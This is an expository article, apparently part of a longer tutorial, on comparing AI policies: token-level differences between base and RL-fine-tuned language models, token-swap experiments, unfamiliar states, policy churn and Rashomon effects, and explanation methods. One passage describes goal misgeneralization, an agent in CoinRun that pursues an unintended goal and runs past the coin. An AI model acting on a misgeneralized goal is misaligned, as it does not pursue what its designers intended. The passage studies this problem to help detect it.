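Suppose a fine-tuned model's answer begins "Thank you", and the base model ranks "Thank" 40th for the first token but ranks "you" first after "Thank". The fine-tuning probably produced the choice of "Thank", but the base model would also have continued with "you".

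### Sorting tokens by their rank in the base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. The researchers had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 questions, always using its most probable token, and looked up how the base model, Llama-2-7b, ranked each token.

| Category | Rank in the base model | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7 |
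| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5 |
| Shifted | Below 3 | 7.8 |

Across this pair and two others, the paper reports that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens were shifted, slightly less than the 7.8 per cent implied by its other figures. Many of the shifted tokens related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and most of the facts were unshifted. The differences between the models also shrank as the answers went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from the base model.

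Ranks alone can't show this, because one changed token can change everything after it. If the chat model writes "sorry", the base model may rank every later word of the refusal first, even though it would never have refused by itself. Lin and colleagues did not swap tokens to test this, but they showed that base models given three example answers and some instructions could match some fine-tuned models, which indirectly supports their conclusion.

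### What reinforcement learning changes

Newer studies mostly examine models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, usually in mathematics. During training, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Researchers can later use the same check to test whether changing a token changes whether the answer is correct.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL), SimpleRL and DAPO. The RL models wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at over 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and over 83 per cent for DAPO, whose training method allows larger changes. A version trained to imitate written solutions differed from the base model at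 many more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces such sparse changes.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, used text written by the base model instead. They studied four pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The RL model's top token differed from the base model's at about 1 to 4 per cent of positions. At those positions, the base model ranked the RL model's choice just below second on average. The paper states that this choice was always among the base model's top five, but its table shows exceptions at 0.01 to 0.12 per cent of positions, or at most about one per 1,000 tokens.

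Most changes occur where the base model is uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a model's uncertainty about a token and the change in that token's log-probability. The top 10 per cent of tokens accounted for 70.3 per cent of the total change. These figures come from maths solutions, and the pattern may differ for agents that use tools. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO had also changed some of the base model's confident predictions, so uncertainty does not predict every change.

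There is no short list of words that reinforcement learning changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted 9,099 changed tokens from 38 correct solutions. About 75 per cent were ordinary changes of wording, 12 per cent concerned mathematical formatting, 2 per cent were numbers, and another 2 per cent were openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait". The same word can also change in some positions and not in others. In the DAPO comparison, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most uses of "the" had hardly changed.

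### Swapping in the other model's tokens

Researchers test whether flagged tokens matter by replacing them and checking whether the final answer changes. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly, and a token matters if it changes that probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL version on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. Both models read the same unfinished solution at every step. If their top tokens matched, the program drew the next token from the base model's probabilities. If not, it used the RL model's top token, and the base model continued from the altered text.

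| What the program did | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Used the base model alone | 10.0 |
| Made the base model start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Started with "Alright", then used the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Used the RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 |
| Used the RL model alone | 19.3 |

The swaps recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning (95 per cent confidence interval 77.0 to 108.6). They affected only about 4 per cent of tokens, though this is still around 250 swaps per solution. The third row is a control, which shows that most of the benefit came from the RL model's choices and only a little from choosing a top token instead of drawing one at random.

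In one problem, the base model had to count pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. It found 51 in one family and 67 in another, and added them to get 118. The base model would then have started a new heading, but the program inserted the RL model's choice, "Wait". The base model wrote most of the text that followed, in which it checked for overlap, found that one pair was in both families, and gave the correct answer of 117. The base model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts by itself.

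The word "Wait" doesn't have this effect everywhere. When a fixed rule inserted it each time the base model began a heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent.

Meng and colleagues swapped tokens in both directions. Their program took the other model's token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded a threshold. These are the results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token:

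| RL version | Model that wrote most of the text | Accuracy without swaps (%) | Swaps per solution | Share of tokens (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 8.2 | 38 | 3.9 | Over 25 |
| SimpleRL | RL | 25.5 | 29 | 5.0 | Under 8.3 |
| DAPO | Base | 8.2 | 280 | 7.8 | Over 44 |
| DAPO | RL | 44.8 | 173 | 10.1 | Under 8.5 |

Swapping a few dozen of the base model's tokens into RL-written text was enough to erase all of SimpleRL's gains. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gains didn't depend on a single token.

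Each swap is a one-step deviation, but these experiments make many swaps in the same solution and measure their combined effect. Forcing "Alright" comes closest to testing a single token. It raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, but forcing "Alright, I" raised it by only 1.6, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. The effect of that one word is therefore rather uncertain.

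### How much of the recovery is automatic

Replacing enough of one model's tokens with another's will always reproduce the other model's output. Akgül and colleagues let the base model write its top token at every step and replaced it wherever the RL model had a different one. They report that this matched the RL model's accuracy exactly, and take it as evidence that the swapped tokens cause the improvement. But they kept the base model's token only where the RL model had the same one, so the result is the RL model's solution, word for word, and the accuracy has to match.

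Swapping only above a threshold leaves more room for the result to differ, though not unlimited room. For a KL threshold $\varepsilon$, Meng and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{RL}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

where $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{RL}}$ are the probabilities of whole solutions with swaps and from the RL model alone, and $N_0$ is the number of tokens the program leaves to the base model. The divergence between whole solutions is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. It is zero at every swap, because the token comes from the RL model, and at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere else. If it averaged 0.0005 over 900 unswapped tokens, the total would be only 0.45, and the two would probably have similar accuracy.

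It is more informative to ask how few swaps are enough, and whether the same number elsewhere would do as well. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of choosing tokens to replace, using three pairs of models on AIME 2024. The best was the signed difference

$$\Delta(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s).$$

The base model draws a token $a$, and the program replaces it if $\Delta$ is far below zero, meaning that the RL model gives it a much lower probability than the base model does. Replacing about 10 per cent of tokens this way was enough to match the RL model's accuracy. Choosing positions by KL divergence took more replacements, and choosing them by the base model's uncertainty took even more. With random positions, accuracy rose much more slowly.

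The signed difference probably does better because it accounts for the token the base model drew. A divergence can be large even when the RL model prefers that same token, and then a swap has no effect. In the SimpleRL test on AIME 2024, only 38 of the 75 swaps per solution changed the token.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, also found that the effect of replacing tokens depends on their position. Qwen3-0.6B-Base's average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 13.0 to 29.1 per cent when Qwen3-8B chose about 4 per cent of the tokens, at points of strong disagreement. Accuracy reached only 26.4 per cent when Qwen3-8B chose 25 per cent of the tokens at random positions, and 25.7 per cent when it wrote the opening part, up to 25 per cent of the tokens. Because Qwen3-8B is a much larger model, the experiment shows where a small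 model needs help, not what fine-tuning changed.

### Different tokens with the same meaning

Counting changed tokens overstates how much a model's reasoning has changed. In Zhang and colleagues' 38 correct solutions, 373 of the 9,472 tokens taken from the RL model changed only how the text was split into tokens. Across all their solutions, the RL model replaced "Perhaps" with "Maybe" 1,309 times.

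Measuring the distance between actions by their next states doesn't help here. The chosen token becomes part of the state, so even "perhaps" and "maybe" always lead to different states.

Merging words with similar meanings would also be risky. Meng and colleagues swapped in tokens from the base model and found that most were plausible, and that even apparently interchangeable choices could change the direction of the solution. They swapped many tokens at once, so this doesn't show that any particular pair of synonyms matters.

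One could test a pair by adding "perhaps" to one copy of an unfinished solution and "maybe" to another, then having the same model finish both many times. This would take a lot of computation. If about 30 per cent of the solutions are correct, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes more than 1,000 continuations of each copy, and a single solution can contain 250 changed tokens.

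### Text that only one model wrote

The model that writes the text determines which states the comparison covers. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per solution and its RL version about 5.7 times. Text from the base model therefore contains few places where the RL model's habit of checking its work would show. Text from the RL model contains many such places, but it puts the base model in unfamiliar states.

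The measurements also depend on which model wrote the text. When the RL model draws the tokens, the average of $\Delta$ is the KL divergence from the RL model to the base model, so it can't be negative. When the base model draws them, the average is minus the KL divergence from the base model to the RL model, so it can't be positive. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* presents the signed difference as better than KL divergence or entropy at telling the two models' texts apart, but this arithmetic guarantees part of that advantage.

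A similar problem arises when a program compares the RL model's top token with a token sampled from the base model. Because sampling is random, the program can report disagreements even between two identical policies.

Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's probability for the token it drew predicts such mismatches with a score of 0.993, where guessing scores 0.5. They discount this result because drawing anything but the top token creates a mismatch almost automatically. The same probability also predicted which positions were in the top 10 per cent by KL divergence, with a score of 0.94 to 0.96. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model mainly where it was unsure.

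Comparing the two models' full next-token probabilities avoids these false disagreements, but it still misses states that the model that wrote the text never reached. To include them, the comparison must use text from both models.

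## When the comparison misleads

The comparison can mislead when one of the policies would never have reached the state by itself. For example, a driving agent may be on a road that the alternative policy would not have taken, or a language model may be given text from another model that it would never have written itself. A policy in such a state still returns an action, because a network returns one for any input, but the action may be close to arbitrary.

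### States that one policy never reaches

Training shapes a policy's actions in the states it encounters, and its actions in other states are a by-product. Lee gives a simple example that uses a table of Q-values instead of a network. The agent crosses a grid of 25 by 16 squares from left to right, moving straight or diagonally, and has to get past a wall to reach the goal. It learned the best path from its usual start. Lee then compared two squares off that path. An optimal policy would reach the goal from only one of them, and this difference could help explain how the wall affects the agent's decisions. The learned policy missed the goal from both, so a comparison based on it would wrongly suggest that the goal can't be reached from either square.

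Networks can do just as badly. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes more fully the experiments with the maze game Amidar that led Lee to compare policies. The player earns reward the first time it covers each stretch of the maze, and the game ends if one of five enemies touches it. The main agent trained for about 50 million actions, until its reward levelled off.

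The researchers first tested agents in states they could reach but normally wouldn't. They either let an agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made 10 or 20 random moves, or gave it control partway through a game that a person or another trained agent had begun. An alternative policy in a comparison also takes over from another agent.

They also tested boards that no amount of play could produce. In one example, they filled in a single stretch of the maze before the start. This left the agent less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth. To see whether the changed boards were simply harder, they trained a new agent on each type:

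| Change to the board | Reward of an agent trained on such boards (% of the main agent's usual reward) |
|---|---|
| Add a stretch of maze | 94 |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74 |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14 |
| Fill in one to four stretches | 77 |
| Start the player in a random place | 90 |

The agents without this special training did worst on boards with filled-in stretches or a random starting position. An agent trained on those boards could earn 77 or 90 per cent of the usual reward, so the failures came mostly from unfamiliarity rather than difficulty. The 14 per cent result with enemies removed is odd, because removing them should make the game easier. It may reflect a training run that went wrong.

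Because the network overestimated the value of unfamiliar states but not of familiar ones, its errors would favour whichever policy had less experience of the state being compared. Suppose the original agent's network correctly predicts 8 points from a state that was common in its training. The alternative's network, which was never trained on that state, predicts 12, but the alternative would earn only 4. Anyone who ranked the two policies by these estimates would wrongly prefer the alternative.

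A useful check is how close the state lies to each policy's own experience. Witty and colleagues compared the activations (the internal numbers) in the last layer of the agent's network with those in training states, and found that the agent did worst in the states furthest from its training. For a comparison of two policies, the check could work as follows:

1. Run each policy by itself and store the last-layer activations for the states it meets.
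2. For each policy, measure the distance from the disagreement state to the nearest stored state.
3. Measure the same distance for fresh states from that policy's own runs.
4. Set the disagreement aside if, for either policy, it is further away than 99 per cent of the fresh states.

Percentages are necessary because distances in two different networks aren't on the same scale. A short distance doesn't guarantee good performance, because, as Witty and colleagues point out, a network could also do badly by treating states as similar when they differ in important ways. If a simulator is available, it is worth running the policy from the state and comparing the return with the network's estimate. A large gap is a second warning sign.

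These results come from one game and one type of network. An agent with more varied training, which began each training game with 50 random moves, earned almost twice as much as the main agent in games that people had started and on all the changed boards. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the reachable states also helps in unreachable ones, because the policy is less likely to rely on coincidences such as the colour of the background. An alternative policy trained from many starting points is therefore a better choice for comparisons in states that another policy reached.

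Whether an alternative policy's arbitrary action matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the alternative models human drivers, its odd action in a strange state isn't evidence of how people would drive. But the same action is a hazard if engineers might hand control to the alternative mid-drive.

### One difference that looks like nine

Suppose the original agent and an alternative differ only in when they change lane. The original agent does so at step 1 of a drive, and the alternative does so at step 10. If the alternative controls the car, the two disagree at each of the nine steps it spends in the old lane, because the original agent would change lane immediately. If the original agent controls the car, they disagree only at step 1, because after that both would stay in the new lane.

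The choice of leader also affects how important the disagreements look. Suppose each extra step in the old lane loses 0.1 points, without discounting, so the alternative earns 0.9 points less than the original agent. The performance difference lemma can divide this loss in two ways. Using the states the alternative visits and the original agent's Q-values, each of the nine disagreements accounts for 0.1 points, because those Q-values are calculated as if the original agent takes over and changes lane on the next step. Using the states the original agent visits and the alternative's Q-values, the single disagreement accounts for all 0.9 points. A program that showed only disagreements worth at least 0.5 points would show nothing in the first case and the lane change in the second.

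Two policies can also disagree several times and still do equally well. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) mentions paths that lead to the same outcome, such as going up and then left or left and then up. If the goal is three squares up and three to the left, a policy that goes up first disagrees three times with one that goes left first, but both arrive after six moves.

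One can check the comparison by letting each policy control the agent in turn, as the DISAGREEMENTS videos do, and then merging related disagreements. One way to merge them is to run both policies from the first disagreement until they reach the same state again, and count everything in between as one difference. In driving, "the same state" has to allow for small gaps, since a car that changed lane later may be a few metres behind.

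This can merge separate differences. For example, the alternative might also fail to brake for a pedestrian at step 5, which is much more serious than the lane disagreement. To find such a difference, one can force the alternative to change lanes at step 1 and then let it drive by itself. The lane disagreements will disappear, but the disagreement about the pedestrian will remain.

### Two runs of the same training

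Some disagreements come from chance in training. Schaul and colleagues measured how often a single network update changes an agent's greedy action, an effect they call policy churn. They tested two types of agent on 15 Atari games, comparing each network with its previous version on states from the agent's recorded play. On average, the greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2.

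Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 recorded steps, but it changed the agent's choices in states across the game. Few specialists expected changes this fast. When the researchers asked more than 50 of them how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states, the median answer was 1,000.

Churn also continues after an agent has stopped improving. Late in training it was still about 5 per cent per update, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing perfectly. Most of the swaps were between actions with different effects, so equivalent actions explain little of this churn. However, churn was higher where the best two actions had similar Q-values, so many of the swaps probably reduced reward very little.

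In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) later found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, three other widely used algorithms, which train a separate network for the policy. In DoubleDQN, the changes built up over further updates. Part of the noise is avoidable, because Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalising changes to the network's output in states outside the current batch of data. This usually improved the agents' scores as well.

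Comparing an agent with an earlier saved copy can mislead because of churn. Even copies one update apart may choose different greedy actions in one out of 20 states, and most of those differences won't reflect anything useful the agent has learned.

Separate training runs can also produce different policies. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies to imitate the same expert in a taxi game, using the same data and changing only the random seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Eighty-two of the policies acted identically in every state they could reach. The other 18 fell into nine groups that each behaved differently, and none of the 18 completed the jobs reliably.

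To separate noise from a real difference, one can train several copies with each recipe and subtract the disagreement between copies. Let $d_{12}$ be the share of states in which a copy from recipe 1 disagrees with a copy from recipe 2. Let $d_{11}$ and $d_{22}$ be the shares for two copies from the same recipe, measured in the same states. The excess disagreement is

$$d_{12}-\tfrac12\left(d_{11}+d_{22}\right).$$

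If the three shares are 30, 22 and 18 per cent, the excess is 10 percentage points, and the recipes' own noise would account for the other 20.

The formula also works for a single state. Let $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ be the shares of copies from the two recipes that choose action $a$. Two copies of recipe 1 disagree with probability $1-\sum_a p(a)^2$, and copies of different recipes disagree with probability $1-\sum_a p(a)q(a)$. Putting these into the formula gives

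$$\tfrac12\sum_a\left[p(a)-q(a)\right]^2.$$

The excess is zero only if each action is as common among one recipe's copies as among the other's. Suppose the agent can brake or carry on. If nine in ten copies of the original agent brake and one in ten copies of the alternative does, the excess is 0.64. If half of each agent's copies brake, the excess is zero, even though a randomly chosen pair has an even chance of disagreeing.

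The comparison describes the training recipes, not an individual agent. If one trained agent is going to drive the car, its decision to brake is real whatever caused it. But if other agents trained with the same recipe would have carried on, it would be wrong to explain the braking by the recipe's reward. Training many agents takes a lot of compute. Using several checkpoints from one run takes less, but they share most of their training history, so they would probably understate how much separate runs differ.

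### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between two policies is reassuring only if they would probably disagree when one of them was wrong. Suppose two policies choose between braking and carrying on, and each is wrong in 10 per cent of states. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82 per cent of states, and only about 1.2 per cent of those agreements are wrong. If they instead learned from similar data and are both wrong in 8 per cent of states, they agree in 96 per cent of states, and about 8.3 per cent of those agreements are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10 per cent error rate of either policy alone.

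The two image-recognition networks that Fridman and colleagues compared shared many errors in this way.

Counting how often the policies are wrong together in states where the right action is known shows whether they share errors. Including an alternative from a different source, such as a written rule, also helps. Neither step helps much with treatment policies if every available record has the same confounding.

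Policies with different aims can also agree as long as those aims call for the same actions. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the intended one, then pursues it competently in new situations. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end would take much the same route through every training level, so comparing them on those levels would show little or no difference.

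Checking every state the policies can reach doesn't solve the problem if the task later changes. Gross and colleagues took five of the taxi policies that had acted identically and asked them to complete more than five jobs. The table shows how often each one succeeded:

| Policy | 5 jobs (%) | 6 jobs (%) | 7 jobs (%) | 8 jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
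| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |

No test on the original task could have distinguished policy 2 from policy 3. All five policies had imitated the same expert, so these results show different ways of generalising, not different aims. But they still show the danger, since even policies with the same training can agree throughout the original task and then behave differently outside it.

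The best way to check for a suspected wrong aim is to build states where it would lead to a different action than the intended aim would, as moving the coin does. These may be states that ordinary runs would almost never produce, including ones with high stakes.

If nobody suspects a particular problem, it can help to run several copies of the agent in a changed environment and look for their first disagreements, which show where the training data stopped determining the action. These disagreements were informative in the taxi game. A majority vote of the five policies always completed seven jobs but never eight, yet a taxi could have completed all ten by choosing well among the actions that at least one policy proposed. This check will miss an error that all the copies share, so it might not have caught the CoinRun problem if every copy had learned to run to the right.

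### The same action for a different reason

Suppose engineers train an alternative policy with a heavy penalty for collisions. In a certain state this policy brakes, and so does the original agent. It is tempting to conclude that the agent brakes for the sake of safety, meaning that it responds to the risk of a collision and would not brake without that risk. The full argument would be:

1. The safety-trained policy brakes in this state.
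2. It brakes because of the risk of a collision.
3. The agent also brakes in this state.
4. Policies that choose the same action in the same state do so for the same reason.
5. Therefore, the agent brakes because of the risk of a collision.

It is easy to check that both policies brake, but harder to show why the safety-trained one does. If copies trained without the safety penalty do not brake in the same state, the penalty probably led to the braking. But it may have done so by teaching the policy to react to brake lights, which usually accompany a risk, rather than to the danger itself.

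The weakest assumption in the comparison is that policies that choose the same action do so for the same reason. A driving agent might brake to save fuel, or because it learned to copy the speed of the car in front.

The taxi experiment provides some evidence against the assumption. Gross and colleagues used saliency to rank the ten state features by their importance to each of the 82 identical policies. Some policies ranked the remaining fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while others reversed the two. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for deep learning models in general. Models with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different input features, and their explanations could differ even when their predictions agreed.

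Saliency is an imperfect guide to a policy's reasons, however. In the paper's table, all 21 taxi rankings put the same feature first, a flag for whether the run is over. That flag presumably never changes while the taxi is driving, so the policies can hardly be using it to decide where to go. Their different results on longer tasks are stronger evidence that the policies differed internally.

One matching action is weak evidence that the agent responds to risk. Matches across thousands of states rule out coincidence, but whether they also rule out other reasons for the agent's actions depends on which states are included.

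Suppose we want to know whether a driving agent brakes in response to collision risk or to brake lights. In a state with both, it would brake under either explanation, so its braking favours neither, however many such states we examine. A fallen tree poses a collision risk but has no brake lights, so it can help distinguish them. Suppose the agent would brake for a tree with probability 0.9 if it responds to risk, but only 0.2 if it responds to brake lights. Each time it brakes for a tree, the odds that it responds to risk rather than brake lights are multiplied by 4.5. After three independent cases, they have been multiplied by about 91.

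A pattern has to be defined before it can be used as evidence. *BXRL* defines a behaviour measure as any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy, with larger numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. The behaviour should consist of actions that recur across many runs, and it should apply only to certain states or types of action. In one example, a music service plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so only its frequency needs explaining.

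The measures that *BXRL* gives as examples are averages over a fixed set of states, which stays the same when the policy changes. For the braking car, one could use

$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_1}\left[\pi(\text{brake}\mid s)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_0}\left[\pi(\text{brake}\mid s)\right],$$

where $D_1$ contains states with a risk of collision and $D_0$ contains matching states without one, with the same speeds and the same number of brake lights. If the agent brakes with probability 0.9 in both sets, the measure is zero and the braking has nothing to do with risk. If it brakes with probability 0.9 in the risky states and 0.1 in the others, the measure is 0.8.

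This is far better evidence than a match with the safety-trained policy, but a behaviour measure depends only on a policy's action probabilities. Two policies that act identically everywhere must therefore get the same score, even if their networks work differently. The measure defines precisely what needs explaining, but finding the reason requires another method. *BXRL* proposes ways to adapt three existing methods for this, though it doesn't provide a finished one.

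One way to look for reasons is to trace the influence of each type of reward. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source $c$ of reward or penalty. The predictors learn from the agent's own experience during training, without affecting what it does:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=\left|r^c_{t+1}\right|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a').$$

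Here $r^c_{t+1}$ is the reward from source $c$ alone. The formula uses its absolute value, so a penalty counts as a strong influence. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program simulates both paths and compares the average influence of each source along them. It might then output the explanation that going down would take the agent through an area with dangerous obstacles.

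In one study, 81 people predicted an agent's routes through two mazes. Of those who saw explanations comparing the agent's policy with other policies, 86 per cent got both routes right, compared with 67 per cent of those who saw average Q-values, 63 per cent of those who saw a map of values and 55 per cent of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the group that saw policy comparisons and the group that saw no explanation was statistically significant.

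These influences aren't the same as the agent's reasons. The formula takes a maximum, so it calculates influence as if later actions lead towards the source, even if the source is a danger. Suppose a car is driving beside a cliff and never leaves the road, so its expected penalty for going over the edge is zero. If the penalty for going over is 100 points and the car could do so on the move after driving straight ahead, the cliff's influence on driving straight ahead is still 90 with $\gamma=0.9$. The predictor shows how close the danger is, while reward decomposition, which splits up the agent's own Q-value, would show the expected penalty from it.

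Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the predictors matched the agent by subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones and choosing the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on the same influences matched it 76 per cent of the time. In states where at least one influence was strong, the simple total matched 83 per cent of choices. In about a quarter of all states, the influences favoured an action the agent did not take, so an explanation built on them would be unreliable there.

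The predictors can still help rule out reasons. If the influence of collisions is about the same whether the car brakes or carries on, but the influence of fuel is very different, safety is a poor explanation for the braking. If the influence of collisions differs a lot, safety is a possible reason but not a proven one, because the predictors are separate networks and the agent's own network may use other information.

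The most direct test is to remove the risk and leave everything else unchanged, such as by putting the pedestrian behind a barrier. If the agent still brakes, it was probably responding to the sight of a pedestrian rather than the danger of hitting one. Retraining the agent without a collision penalty instead tests whether it needed the penalty to learn to brake.

### Choosing the alternative after seeing the results

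An analyst who has seen many comparisons can pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer. For example, a motorway agent may look cautious beside a reckless policy and bold beside a timid one. A company that shows customers only the first comparison would mislead them, even if every number in it were correct.

The more comparisons an analyst makes, the more likely it is that at least one will show a difference by chance. Suppose an analyst compares the agent with 20 alternative policies that are no more dangerous than it is, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significantly more dangerous in the test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one alternative looks significantly more dangerous is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Trying several random seeds, distance measures or thresholds has a similar effect. *BXRL* notes that in complex tasks many related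 measures may describe the same behaviour, which gives the analyst still more results to choose from.

An analyst can guard against selective reporting by writing down the alternatives, states, measure and threshold before running the comparison, and then reporting every result. If the analyst needs to explore first, they can use one set of runs to choose the comparison and a fresh set to report it. Fresh runs remove the advantage of a lucky result, but they don't correct a biased choice of alternatives. A reckless alternative will make the agent look cautious in the new runs too, so customers also need to see a comparison with a timid one.
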